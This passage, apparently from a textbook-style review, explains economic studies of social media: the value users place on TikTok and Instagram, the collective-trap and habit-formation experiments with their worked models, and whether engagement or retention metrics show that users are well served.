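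The numbers were slightly different in a 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, and articles written before the paper was published may quote that version. In the draft, users asked for $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Most Instagram users wanted everyone to stay, and the median user would have had to be paid $10 to agree to everyone leaving. The average payment required was −$6, which is close to zero on a scale from −$200 to $200, and a minority with strong objections to Instagram pulled it below zero.

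The last row of the table does not fit the others well. Only a third of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60 percent had chosen a month without it on campus. For Instagram, more users rejected the platform in the survey question than in the campus choice. The campus choice covered four weeks at one university and involved real payments, while the survey question was hypothetical and covered the whole world permanently. A student might welcome a month's break for everyone and still not want TikTok abolished. The safest conclusion is that between a third and three-fifths of these users would, in some sense, rather do without the platform.

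The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps such as Google Maps, since few people use them for fear of being left out. If students simply disliked technology companies, or enjoyed taking other people's phones away, they should have wanted to get rid of map apps too. On average they wanted to keep them, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. But students also valued map apps less when asked about everyone losing them, so part of the drop for social media probably comes from a general dislike of technology or how the questions worked. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps.

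The average prices for leaving may be too high because students could not give a negative price for leaving by themselves, since anyone who wants to leave can do so for free. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages as if everyone who asked for nothing would have paid the maximum to leave. The averages for leaving alone fell to $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, still well above zero.

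### Why leaving together might not last

Together, the answers to the three sets of questions show what an average TikTok user gains or loses in each situation, compared with nobody using it.

| | Other students stay on TikTok | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | +$39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the −$24 minus the $55 she would need to be paid to leave on her own. It is similar to the −$65 reported by students who really were not on TikTok. These figures are rough because they combine averages and treat students at one university as representative of everyone.

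A student is better off staying on TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they leave. But if all of them stay, each ends up at −$24, compared with zero if all of them leave. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a joint pledge to quit would be hard to keep, because each student would be tempted back even if the others kept their word. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy being among the few on campus who know the latest trends, or may like TikTok as a source of information but dislike dealing with people they know on it.

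Companies can also profit by making things worse for people who don't use their products. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that TikTok hides the comments on videos from people without an account, and that X, formerly Twitter, blocks them from seeing full threads. If features like these bring in new users, both use and prices will rise even though the product is no better for existing users.

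The damage from being left out probably depends on who else is on the platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) used choices by 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X to study the value of particular connections, as distinct from the total number of users. Dana would hardly notice if a million strangers left Facebook, but if the 25 other parents moved their group elsewhere, she could leave too.

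### Is being left out as bad as people expect?

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out, such as being "completely out of the loop". Among TikTok users, 40 percent mentioned this fear, 33 percent mentioned addiction or a lack of self-control, and 31 percent said it was entertaining. TikTok users therefore seem to stay for several reasons, and being trapped by other people's use of the platform is only one of them.

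The students were predicting how it would feel to be left out, and they may have been wrong. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform, 38 percent mentioned missing out when asked how they would feel as the only person to leave, 35 percent expected not to mind, and 18 percent thought it would do them good.

The deactivation experiments provide a partial check, because their participants left while other people stayed. In 2018 they were no lonelier after four weeks than people who had stayed on Facebook, and their mood was slightly better. If being left out had been as unpleasant as a price of $100 suggests, they should have reported it in at least some of their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the disadvantage of staying away could come from actual exclusion or from misperceptions. To the extent that people only imagine being left out, the trap is another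 case of wrongly predicting life without the service.

The comparison is limited because Facebook users in 2018 were older than these students and could still use Messenger, whereas a 20-year-old who leaves Instagram may lose touch with people who make their plans there. A missed invitation can also matter to someone even if she never finds out and her mood stays the same.

### How far the student results reach

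The mass deactivations of TikTok and Instagram never took place. The researchers had told students that they would carry one out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never recruited enough. They acknowledge that this approach came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment thought, on average, that there was a 45 percent chance of a deactivation, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform's existence any more highly. So disbelief does not seem to explain the negative values, but the students were still answering questions about an event that nobody has experienced.

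Many students also declined to take part. Among active users who started the survey, 57 percent of those on TikTok and 46 percent of those on Instagram agreed to join the deactivation study. Those who refused often cited privacy, but many did not want to leave while their friends stayed. People who get the most out of a platform are probably the most likely to refuse. The researchers also questioned those who refused the Instagram study, and 39 percent of them preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of participants. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent for everyone asked.

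The users were 72 percent female, and the average participant was 21. The study ran during the summer holidays, when students see less of each other in person and may value social media more. It provides little evidence about, for example, a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow her grandchildren. In the policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues accept that older adults may be less afraid of missing out. They do not recommend banning social media for adults, since many students would lose something they value. Some of the team have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

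### Prices or mood surveys?

The main argument for trusting prices is that people set them by weighing everything they care about against real money. In 2018, 39 percent of participants asked for more than the $102 offered and went without it. Their prices reflected news, friendships and obligations as well as mood, weighted as they saw fit. Students who used TikTok every day asked for $23 more than less frequent users, as we would expect if prices measure something real. The gain in mood, by contrast, is small and could partly come from people's expectations. Allcott and colleagues conclude from the prices and from continued use that Facebook provides large benefits, even though their experiment found that leaving improved mood.

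The argument for mood surveys starts from the way stated prices change with the question. In *How much would you pay to use Facebook?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that people would pay a median of $1 for a month of Facebook but would want a median of $59 to give it up for a month. Sunstein regards the $1 as a protest against being charged for something that used to be free, so it does not show that Facebook is nearly worthless. He also thinks the $59 may greatly overstate how much Facebook improves people's lives. The Texas researchers asked half their students what a week of Facebook was worth and the other half how much they would need to be paid to give it up, and found no significant difference. The gap Sunstein found may therefore come mostly from asking people to pay.

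Surveys are also easier for people to answer. Dana only has to remember how anxious she felt during her month off social media, whereas to name a price in advance she has to predict what a month off would be like without ever having tried one.

In the 2018 sample, leaving Facebook improved well-being by about as much as an extra $30,000 of yearly income would predict. That is roughly $2,300 over four weeks, more than 20 times the median asking price of $100. This difference is no reason to dismiss the $100, because reported mood is only weakly related to income, so converting mood into money overstates the effect.

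The prices show that most users would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. This result holds across platforms and methods, although the amounts differ, but it does not show that users are better off because the platform exists. The $31 billion figure estimates the cost of compensating every American Facebook user as if each were the only one leaving. If Facebook users resembled the students on TikTok, Facebook's existence could be worth far less to them than that, or even have a negative value, but the student experiments did not cover Facebook.

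These prices also don't show whether people use a platform the right amount. Dana asks for $80 to give up all of Facebook, mostly because she would lose the parents' group, which takes her five minutes a day. She could ask for nothing to give up the scrolling alone.

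## How much social media use is habit that users themselves would rather cut?

In 2020 Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, this time with the economist Lena Song, tried to measure unwanted social media use by helping people cut back instead of paying them to leave. Their 2021 paper, *Digital Addiction*, estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. About half of that estimate comes directly from what people did when they could set limits for themselves, and the rest comes from a model of how habits build up.

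### A payment and a tool

The team recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The researchers defined social media broadly, as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially spent 153 minutes a day on these. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who finished the study. Only about 6 percent dropped out after learning which groups they were in.

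A randomly chosen quarter of participants were offered money to cut back. A separate random draw gave 60 percent of all participants a tool for setting time limits, so some people got both and some got neither.

The researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. They announced the payment three weeks before it began, to see whether people would prepare for it.

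The tool let people choose a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in a moment of temptation. When someone reached a limit, the app closed. Another random draw determined whether they could then get more time immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but the surveys asked what limits they would like and encouraged them to enter those.

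### What people did

While the payments lasted, people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used social media 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. This gradual fading suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

Of the people who received the tool, 89 percent set at least one limit that would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, after the surveys had ended, 78 percent still had such a limit. Access to the tool lowered social media use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

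The popularity of the limits suggests self-control problems, because people who always stop when they mean to don't need a tool to stop them. The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the tool for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. About 58 percent would give up some money to keep it, and on average people valued it at $4.20. The researchers carried out these choices for only a few randomly selected people, so the daily use of the limits is stronger evidence than the valuations.

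The 89 percent probably overstates how many people would set limits unprompted. At the start, only 23 percent said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their phone use, and 5 percent already used an app for it. The researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect if the surveys had not guided people through the setup. But encouragement does not easily explain why people kept the limits for weeks afterwards. Only about 4 percent switched them off permanently.

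The limits also reduced total screen time by much less than 22 minutes. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone, which people were less likely to have limited. By their own estimates, people also spent 4 more minutes a day using social media on other devices.

### Habit and temptation in one model

To estimate how much use people would cut if they had no self-control problems, the researchers built a model with a stock of habit and a temptation. Past use adds to the stock, and the stock shrinks over time. Temptation is an extra pull that people feel only at the moment of use and would not have taken into account when planning ahead. In its simplest version, the model has two equations, here with use and habit both in minutes a day:

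habit in the next three weeks = *r* × (habit now + use now)

use now = *a* + *k* × habit now + *m* × (*T* − *p*)

Here *r* is the share of habit that remains after three weeks, *k* is how strongly habit raises use, and *a* is the person's underlying taste for social media. *T* is temptation in dollars per hour. The price of an hour's use, *p*, is normally zero, but it is $2.50 for someone who loses that amount for every hour she spends on social media. The number *m* converts dollars into minutes.

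Each part of the experiment supplies one of the unknowns.

| What the researchers observed | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes | Sensitivity to price, *m* | 22.4 minutes per dollar |
| Use stayed 19.2 and then 12.3 minutes lower | Survival of habit, *r* | 0.30 |
| The same figures | Strength of habit, *k* | 1.15 |
| Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks | Temptation, *T* | $1.09 an hour |
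| The control group used social media 6.1 minutes a day more than it had predicted | Temptation that people did not foresee | $0.27 an hour |

The habit figures come from the way the effect of the payment faded. If habit did not survive from one three-week period to the next, use would return to normal as soon as the payments stopped. The faster the effect fades between the second and third periods, the smaller *r* must be:

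*r* = 12.3 ÷ 19.2 − 19.2 ÷ 55.9 ≈ 0.30

*k* = 19.2 ÷ (0.30 × 55.9) ≈ 1.15

The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, as much as a price of 24.3 ÷ 22.4 = $1.09 an hour would have, so on this assumption temptation has about the same effect on use as a subsidy of that size. The assumption is cautious, because many people gave themselves extra time after reaching a limit, and some temptation probably remained.

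The last row shows that people are only partly aware of the problem. The control group kept slightly underestimating its future use, even though the researchers reminded participants how much they had used social media over the previous three weeks and offered money for accurate forecasts. In the model, people foresee about three-quarters of the temptation they will feel, so they want limits but still underestimate their use.

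### Dana takes three weeks off

Suppose Dana spends 60 minutes a day on Facebook and has done so for a long time. Her habit has settled at 26 minutes, the level at which new use exactly replaces what fades. If she stays off Facebook for three weeks, 30 percent of the habit survives:

0.30 × 26 ≈ 8

Her habit is now 18 minutes below its usual level. Each minute of lost habit lowers her use by 1.15 minutes, so when she returns she spends about 21 minutes a day less than before. Her renewed use then rebuilds the habit.

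| Period | Minutes a day on Facebook | Below her old level |
|---|---|---|
| The break | 0 | 60 |
| Weeks 1 to 3 after it | 39 | 21 |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 47 | 13 |
| Weeks 7 to 9 | 51 | 9 |
| Weeks 10 to 12 | 55 | 5 |

After the first three weeks back, the gap shrinks by about a third in each period, so a single break helps for a month or two but does not permanently change how much she uses Facebook. These numbers are rough because the margin of error for *r* runs from 0.11 to 0.49.

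### From 24 minutes to 48

Habit also explains why the estimate of unwanted use is twice the effect of the limits. When temptation makes Dana stay longer tonight, it adds to the habit that draws her back next week. In the long run, each minute of daily use sustains another 0.49 minutes through habit, and that extra use sustains more in turn. Without temptation, use would eventually fall by:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

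That is 31 percent of the 153 minutes people spent at the start.

The experiment was too short to confirm this doubling, and one result counts against it. If the limits had weakened people's habits, the effect should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The team suggests that people may have become less motivated to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations, however, gave more than 48 minutes, partly because they did not assume that the limits removed all temptation. The experiment therefore measured a 16 percent reduction from one tool, while the 31 percent reduction is a plausible estimate that depends on the model.

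People also differ widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reported that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32 percent, including 13 percent for whom they add more than 100 minutes. The researchers inferred this spread from how strict people's limits were, so, like the average, it depends partly on the model. Their earlier working paper put the group below 10 minutes at 26 percent. But the survey answers also varied widely. At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, while those who thought they used them too much wanted to cut back by an average of 34 percent.

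### Do people foresee their habits?

Habit formation alone does not show that anyone is making a mistake. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call a person addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to jogging, religion or music as well as to cigarettes. An addiction is harmful if past consumption lowers a person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. A rational person foresees these effects and considers them when deciding how much to consume. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that unhappiness often led to the addiction and that addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them.

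If this account is right, a smoker who knows that cigarettes will cost more next year should start cutting down now, so that her habit is weaker when the price goes up. Gruber and Köszegi found in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that smokers cut down after a state enacts a tax increase but before it takes effect. Smokers therefore look ahead to some extent, but they could still have a self-control problem, because a person can foresee a temptation and give in to it anyway.

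The payment for using less social media created the same situation. People knew three weeks in advance that each hour of use would soon cost them $2.50, and weakening their habit beforehand would have made the money easier to earn. Given the measured strength of habit, the model predicts that fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. People actually cut it by 5 minutes a day over the three weeks, mostly soon after the announcement, when preparing would have helped least. In the second half of the wait, they cut it by only 2 minutes a day, or 12 percent of the predicted amount.

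The researchers attribute the difference to projection bias. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express it as a weighted average:

predicted enjoyment = (1 − *α*) × enjoyment with future tastes + *α* × enjoyment with present tastes

If *α* is 0, people predict their future tastes correctly, and if it is 1, they expect their tastes to stay as they are. One of their examples is an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, 42 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 26 percent if they had just eaten. Allcott and colleagues estimate an *α* of about 0.9 for social media, which means that people account for only about a tenth of the habit they are building.

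But when asked just before the payments began, participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the money stopped. Their mistake seems to be inattention, since they knew about the habit but did not act on it. The experiment's design may also have made them look less forward-looking than they were. During the wait, the researchers sent three text messages reminding people that they would earn nothing for changing their use early. The messages prevented confusion about the dates but may also have discouraged some people from preparing.

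Learning could also explain why use stayed lower. Perhaps people discovered that an evening with less Instagram was pleasant. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from habit. The accurate predictions count somewhat against learning, because people who could predict the effect beforehand had little left to discover. The fading of the effect also fits habit better, unless people forget within weeks what they have learned.

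### What the fall in use after deactivation shows

In the 2020 deactivation experiment, the longer break reduced later use of Facebook by 23 percent and of Instagram by 15 percent. The less reliable figures from 2018 also show a fall. In the habit model, six weeks away would reduce use by a little under a third over the following two months. Habit could therefore account for the whole fall on both platforms, although the model is based on different people and a wider set of apps.

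A drop in Facebook use after deactivation does not show whether the habit was good or bad for users, because rational users, users with projection bias and users who had learned something new could all return and use Facebook less.

The unexpected 14 percent drop in people's asking price in 2018 fits projection bias or learning better than perfect foresight. The drop after deactivation most likely happened because people's habits weakened without their giving those habits much thought, perhaps with some learning as well. The evidence that some of the use was unwanted is the demand for limits. This demand is even harder to reconcile with the rational account, in which a person's present and future choices all follow one consistent plan. Someone with such a plan would not pay for a tool that prevents her from changing her mind.

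### Is "addiction" the right word?

The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases does not list it either, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*, although it includes a disorder for video games. Researchers disagree about whether to call the problem excessive, problematic or pathological use.

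Calling it addiction may also group very different people together. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools for limiting one's own device use, distinguishes a minority whose use causes distress or disrupts their lives from the majority who have everyday trouble with self-control. A label that suits the minority could make the majority's everyday trouble sound like an illness.

Allcott and colleagues reply that economists define addiction precisely, as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems, and that researchers can measure both. Economists have used the same approach to study smoking and drinking. The two components also resemble the psychiatric description of gambling disorder, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite the harm.

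The reply justifies "addiction" as a technical term, but the experiment gives little reason to call the typical participant an addict in the everyday sense. People gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that much of it mattered little to them. In the survey, 84 percent said they often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, but those signs include checking one's phone on waking. More worryingly, 41 percent had at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut back. "Self-control problem" describes the average result more accurately, though "addiction" may fit some of the people who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

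Whether social media use is called a habit or an addiction can have legal consequences. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the first social media addiction case to reach trial found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

### What the unwanted minutes cost

By Dana's own standards, the first minute she stays beyond her plan costs her almost nothing. In the model the cost rises steadily, until the last minute costs her at a rate of $1.09 an hour, so the average is about 55 cents an hour:

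0.405 hours × $0.545 ≈ $0.22 a day

Over three weeks this comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 people would give up to keep the tool. For 254 million American users, Allcott and colleagues estimate a total of about $20.3 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. On these figures, most people are right to keep their accounts but use them for too long each day.

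The comparison probably makes social media look better than it is. Surplus estimates can include what people would lose by being left out. The $20.3 billion excludes the unwanted use that habit adds over the long run, and any lasting benefit or harm from years of use, which the experiment could not measure. It also excludes effects on other people. For example, Dana's self-control problem adds to her friends' if her late-night posts keep them online.

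The effects on well-being were small and uncertain. People paid to cut back scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being, the same gain as among people who left Facebook in 2018. This result was only borderline significant after correction for the number of outcomes. The gain came mainly from better concentration, while happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. People with the time limits gained 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance.

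Allcott and colleagues suggest judging the features that keep people on an app by how they affect the amount of time people want to spend on it in future. Some features are entertaining enough that people would want to allow themselves more time, while others make people want to restrict their use. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that tracks only time spent cannot tell which it has built. It would have to ask users, before they open the app, whether they want the feature switched on.

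## When does a high return rate show that users are well served?

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes engagement, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched, from retention, measured by visits or by daily or monthly active users. A return visit seems to be better evidence of benefit than engagement, because someone who has closed an app has had time to think before opening it again. The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use is based on time spent, and people who stay too long may still be right to come back.

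### What has to be true

Retention ranks two products correctly only if users learn how each one affects them. The effects must appear soon enough to notice, and users must attribute them to the product. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list limited personal experience among the reasons people's choices can differ from their true interests. Credit card holders learn to pay on time because a late fee soon follows a late payment, but a middle-aged worker gets no such signal about whether she is saving enough for retirement. People also learn little from the experience of others. When Enron and WorldCom collapsed and wiped out the retirement savings their employees held in company stock, workers at other American firms hardly reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock.

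A user can tell within minutes that an app bores her, but it is harder for her to tell that an app makes her slightly more anxious the following week, because her job and her sleep also affect her mood.

Users must also be able to act on what they know. Temptation can prevent this, and so can not getting round to a decision. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. Six months after being hired, 25 to 43 percent of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when they were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. A social media account also stays open until its owner closes it, so an open account is weaker evidence that the user is well served than a series of deliberate visits is.

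Finally, users must be able to leave a bad product for something better without being cut off from other people. A bad product can keep its users if every alternative is worse, or if leaving means being left out of a group that stays (the collective trap).

### Two versions of an app

Suppose a company tests two versions of an app. Version A gives Dana 5 units of enjoyment in the evening and 4 more later, perhaps because she used it to arrange a walk with a friend. Version B gives her 8 units in the evening, but she loses 3 later because she sleeps badly. In total, A gives her 9 units, B gives her 5, and doing something else would give her 6, so she should use A but not B.

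When Dana decides what to do, however, she may give the later effects less than their full weight. If that weight is *w*, the two versions seem to be worth:

version A = 5 + 4*w*

version B = 8 − 3*w*

She uses a version if it seems to be worth more than 6.

| Weight on later effects | A seems worth | B seems worth | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 7.7 | Uses B, drops A |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 | Uses either, prefers B |
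| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | Uses either, prefers A |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Uses A, drops B |

At a weight of 0.3, both versions keep their users, and B looks better to anyone who tries both. Yet each evening on B leaves Dana 1 unit worse off than doing something else, while each evening on A leaves her 3 units better off. Even at a weight of 0.5, a company that gave each user only one version would see no difference in retention. Retention is higher for A only when the weight is above two-thirds, because Dana then gives up B.

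A weight of 1 is enough only if Dana has good alternatives. If doing something else were worth 4, she would be right to keep using B. The alternative might be worth that little because there is nothing else to do, or because all her friends are on the app and she would miss them. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

The experience that would raise the weight depends on why it is low. If Dana hasn't connected her bad sleep with the app, she needs enough evenings with and without it to see a pattern. Tossing a coin to decide which evenings to skip would help, since otherwise she might open the app mostly after bad days and blame it for bad sleep that those days caused. She would learn faster from a harm that appears the same night than from one that takes a month.

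If she knows about the bad sleep but cares less about tomorrow once evening comes, more experience may not change much. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with an investment that costs 4 units and returns 6 one period later. The investor gives future costs and benefits half weight. In advance, she counts a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3, so she plans to invest. When the time comes, she counts the full cost of 4 but still a benefit of 3, so she doesn't invest.

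Dana would therefore do better to decide in the morning, when both the evening and its aftermath are in the future, so she gives both a weight of 0.3. Version A then seems worth 2.7, doing something else 1.8 and version B 1.5, which is the correct order. But if she hadn't noticed what version B does to her sleep, she would still rank it first in the morning. Asking people before they open an app can reveal temptation, but not harm they are unaware of.

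### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of temptation on platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading them.

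Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model treats the reflective self's wishes as what the person really wants. Dana looks at one post after another. While she still wants something from the session, each post is worth *v* to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each post there is a probability *q* that she wants to see more. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave. But with probability *p*, a post hooks her impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before she has thought about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

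posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first part covers the posts Dana wanted to see and the second part covers the rest. If *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, she wants five posts, which are worth 10 units more to her than spending the time elsewhere.

| Moreishness, *p* | Unwanted posts | All posts viewed | Net value |
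|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | She no longer visits | 0 | 0 |

As the posts become more moreish, Dana sees more of them and gets less out of each visit. At 0.92 a visit would do her more harm than good, so she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. A company tracking session length would see her sessions get steadily longer until she suddenly left.

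Longer sessions can also mean that users are better served. If Dana viewed nine posts because she wanted nine, the visit would be worth 18 units instead of 6, but the company would record nine posts either way. Moreish content can also be more valuable, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point. Even without temptation, engagement can be a poor measure of value, for example when a series of long instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. In the model, engagement is a good measure when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

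In this model, return visits are more informative about welfare than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees how long the impulsive self will stay. If Dana returns, she must be getting at least as much from the visit as she would elsewhere. But she returns whether the visit is worth 10 units or 1, so retention doesn't show how much better the app is for her than the alternative.

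Real users may not meet even that minimum. Many people in the 2018 Facebook experiment said they opened the site automatically, and people only partly foresee how tempted they will be. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video shared through another app can bring someone to a platform before she has decided to visit.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw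 both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking only 0.06 SD higher than the most recent ones. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the recent political tweets. The chosen political tweets also expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (by 0.37 SD). Across all tweets, the ranking made people feel more of every emotion the researchers measured, including happiness.

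The ranking had a much larger effect on use. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Users' own ratings suggest that the ranking improved the feed slightly overall but made the selection of political tweets worse, while a company that looked only at use would conclude that it was a great improvement. The two results come from different people and years, and the audit covered only the top of the feed at one moment. It also measured what people wanted to see, not how they felt after a month of seeing it.

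Choosing tweets by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, much of this hostility disappeared without users seeing more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might get different results. Still, someone who wants to understand her political opponents could rate each of their tweets poorly and regret the resulting feed.

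### Experiments that hid toxic posts

If angry posts hold people's attention without making them better off, removing the posts should reduce use without reducing welfare. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that tested whether use falls, with 742 people who installed a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random half of them. It hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, about 7 percent of what they would have seen. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity.

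Over six weeks, people whose toxic posts were hidden spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and 0.6 fewer minutes on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, but they opened it 1.4 fewer times a day. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networks and messaging sites, which suggests most of the lost time moved there. Under a stricter test that accounts for similarities between each person's days, the overall drop in engagement was borderline significant.

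The researchers found no significant change in well-being, but only 384 people answered the survey that measured it. A simple comparison of two groups from a sample that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 SD or more, which is several times the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. The experiment therefore shows that toxic posts can increase use, but not whether hiding them makes users better or worse off.

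To learn more about welfare, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for hateful posts than for similar neutral ones. The amount did not differ between posts that were profane but not hateful and milder versions, and people found the profane posts more entertaining. Curiosity could explain the clicks in both cases, but only the hateful posts seem to have made people worse off.

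Kalra (2025) found a larger effect on use in a far larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Users who received random posts instead of a personalized selection saw 27 percent less toxic content and used the platform 35 percent less. But a random feed also shows people fewer of the posts they like, such as cooking videos or cricket highlights, so the reduction in toxic content cannot account for the whole drop in use, and may not account for most of it.

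Less hostile feeds don't always reduce use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Their 9,386 participants saw either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, demoted hostile ones, or added material such as reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes.

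Participants with altered feeds felt slightly less hostile toward the other party (0.03 SD) but reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.04 SD). The worse experiences came mainly from the feeds with added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. If time spent tracked welfare, the same kinds of change must have been bad for people on Facebook but good for people on X. That is hard to check because well-being did not detectably change, but these feeds give no reason to believe it.

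### Weeks and years

Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a longer test reversed the result. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, chiefly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertising, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5 percent within three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

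In both cases, users seem to have learned something that eventually affected how much they used the product. This supports measuring retention over years instead of weeks. However, clickbait should be one of the easiest problems to learn about, because it disappoints people within seconds of a click and they know what disappointed them. If that disappointment takes months to affect use, a slight rise in anxiety may never affect it. The figures also lack margins of error, and a return to higher use does not by itself show that people are better off.

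### Measures closer to considered welfare

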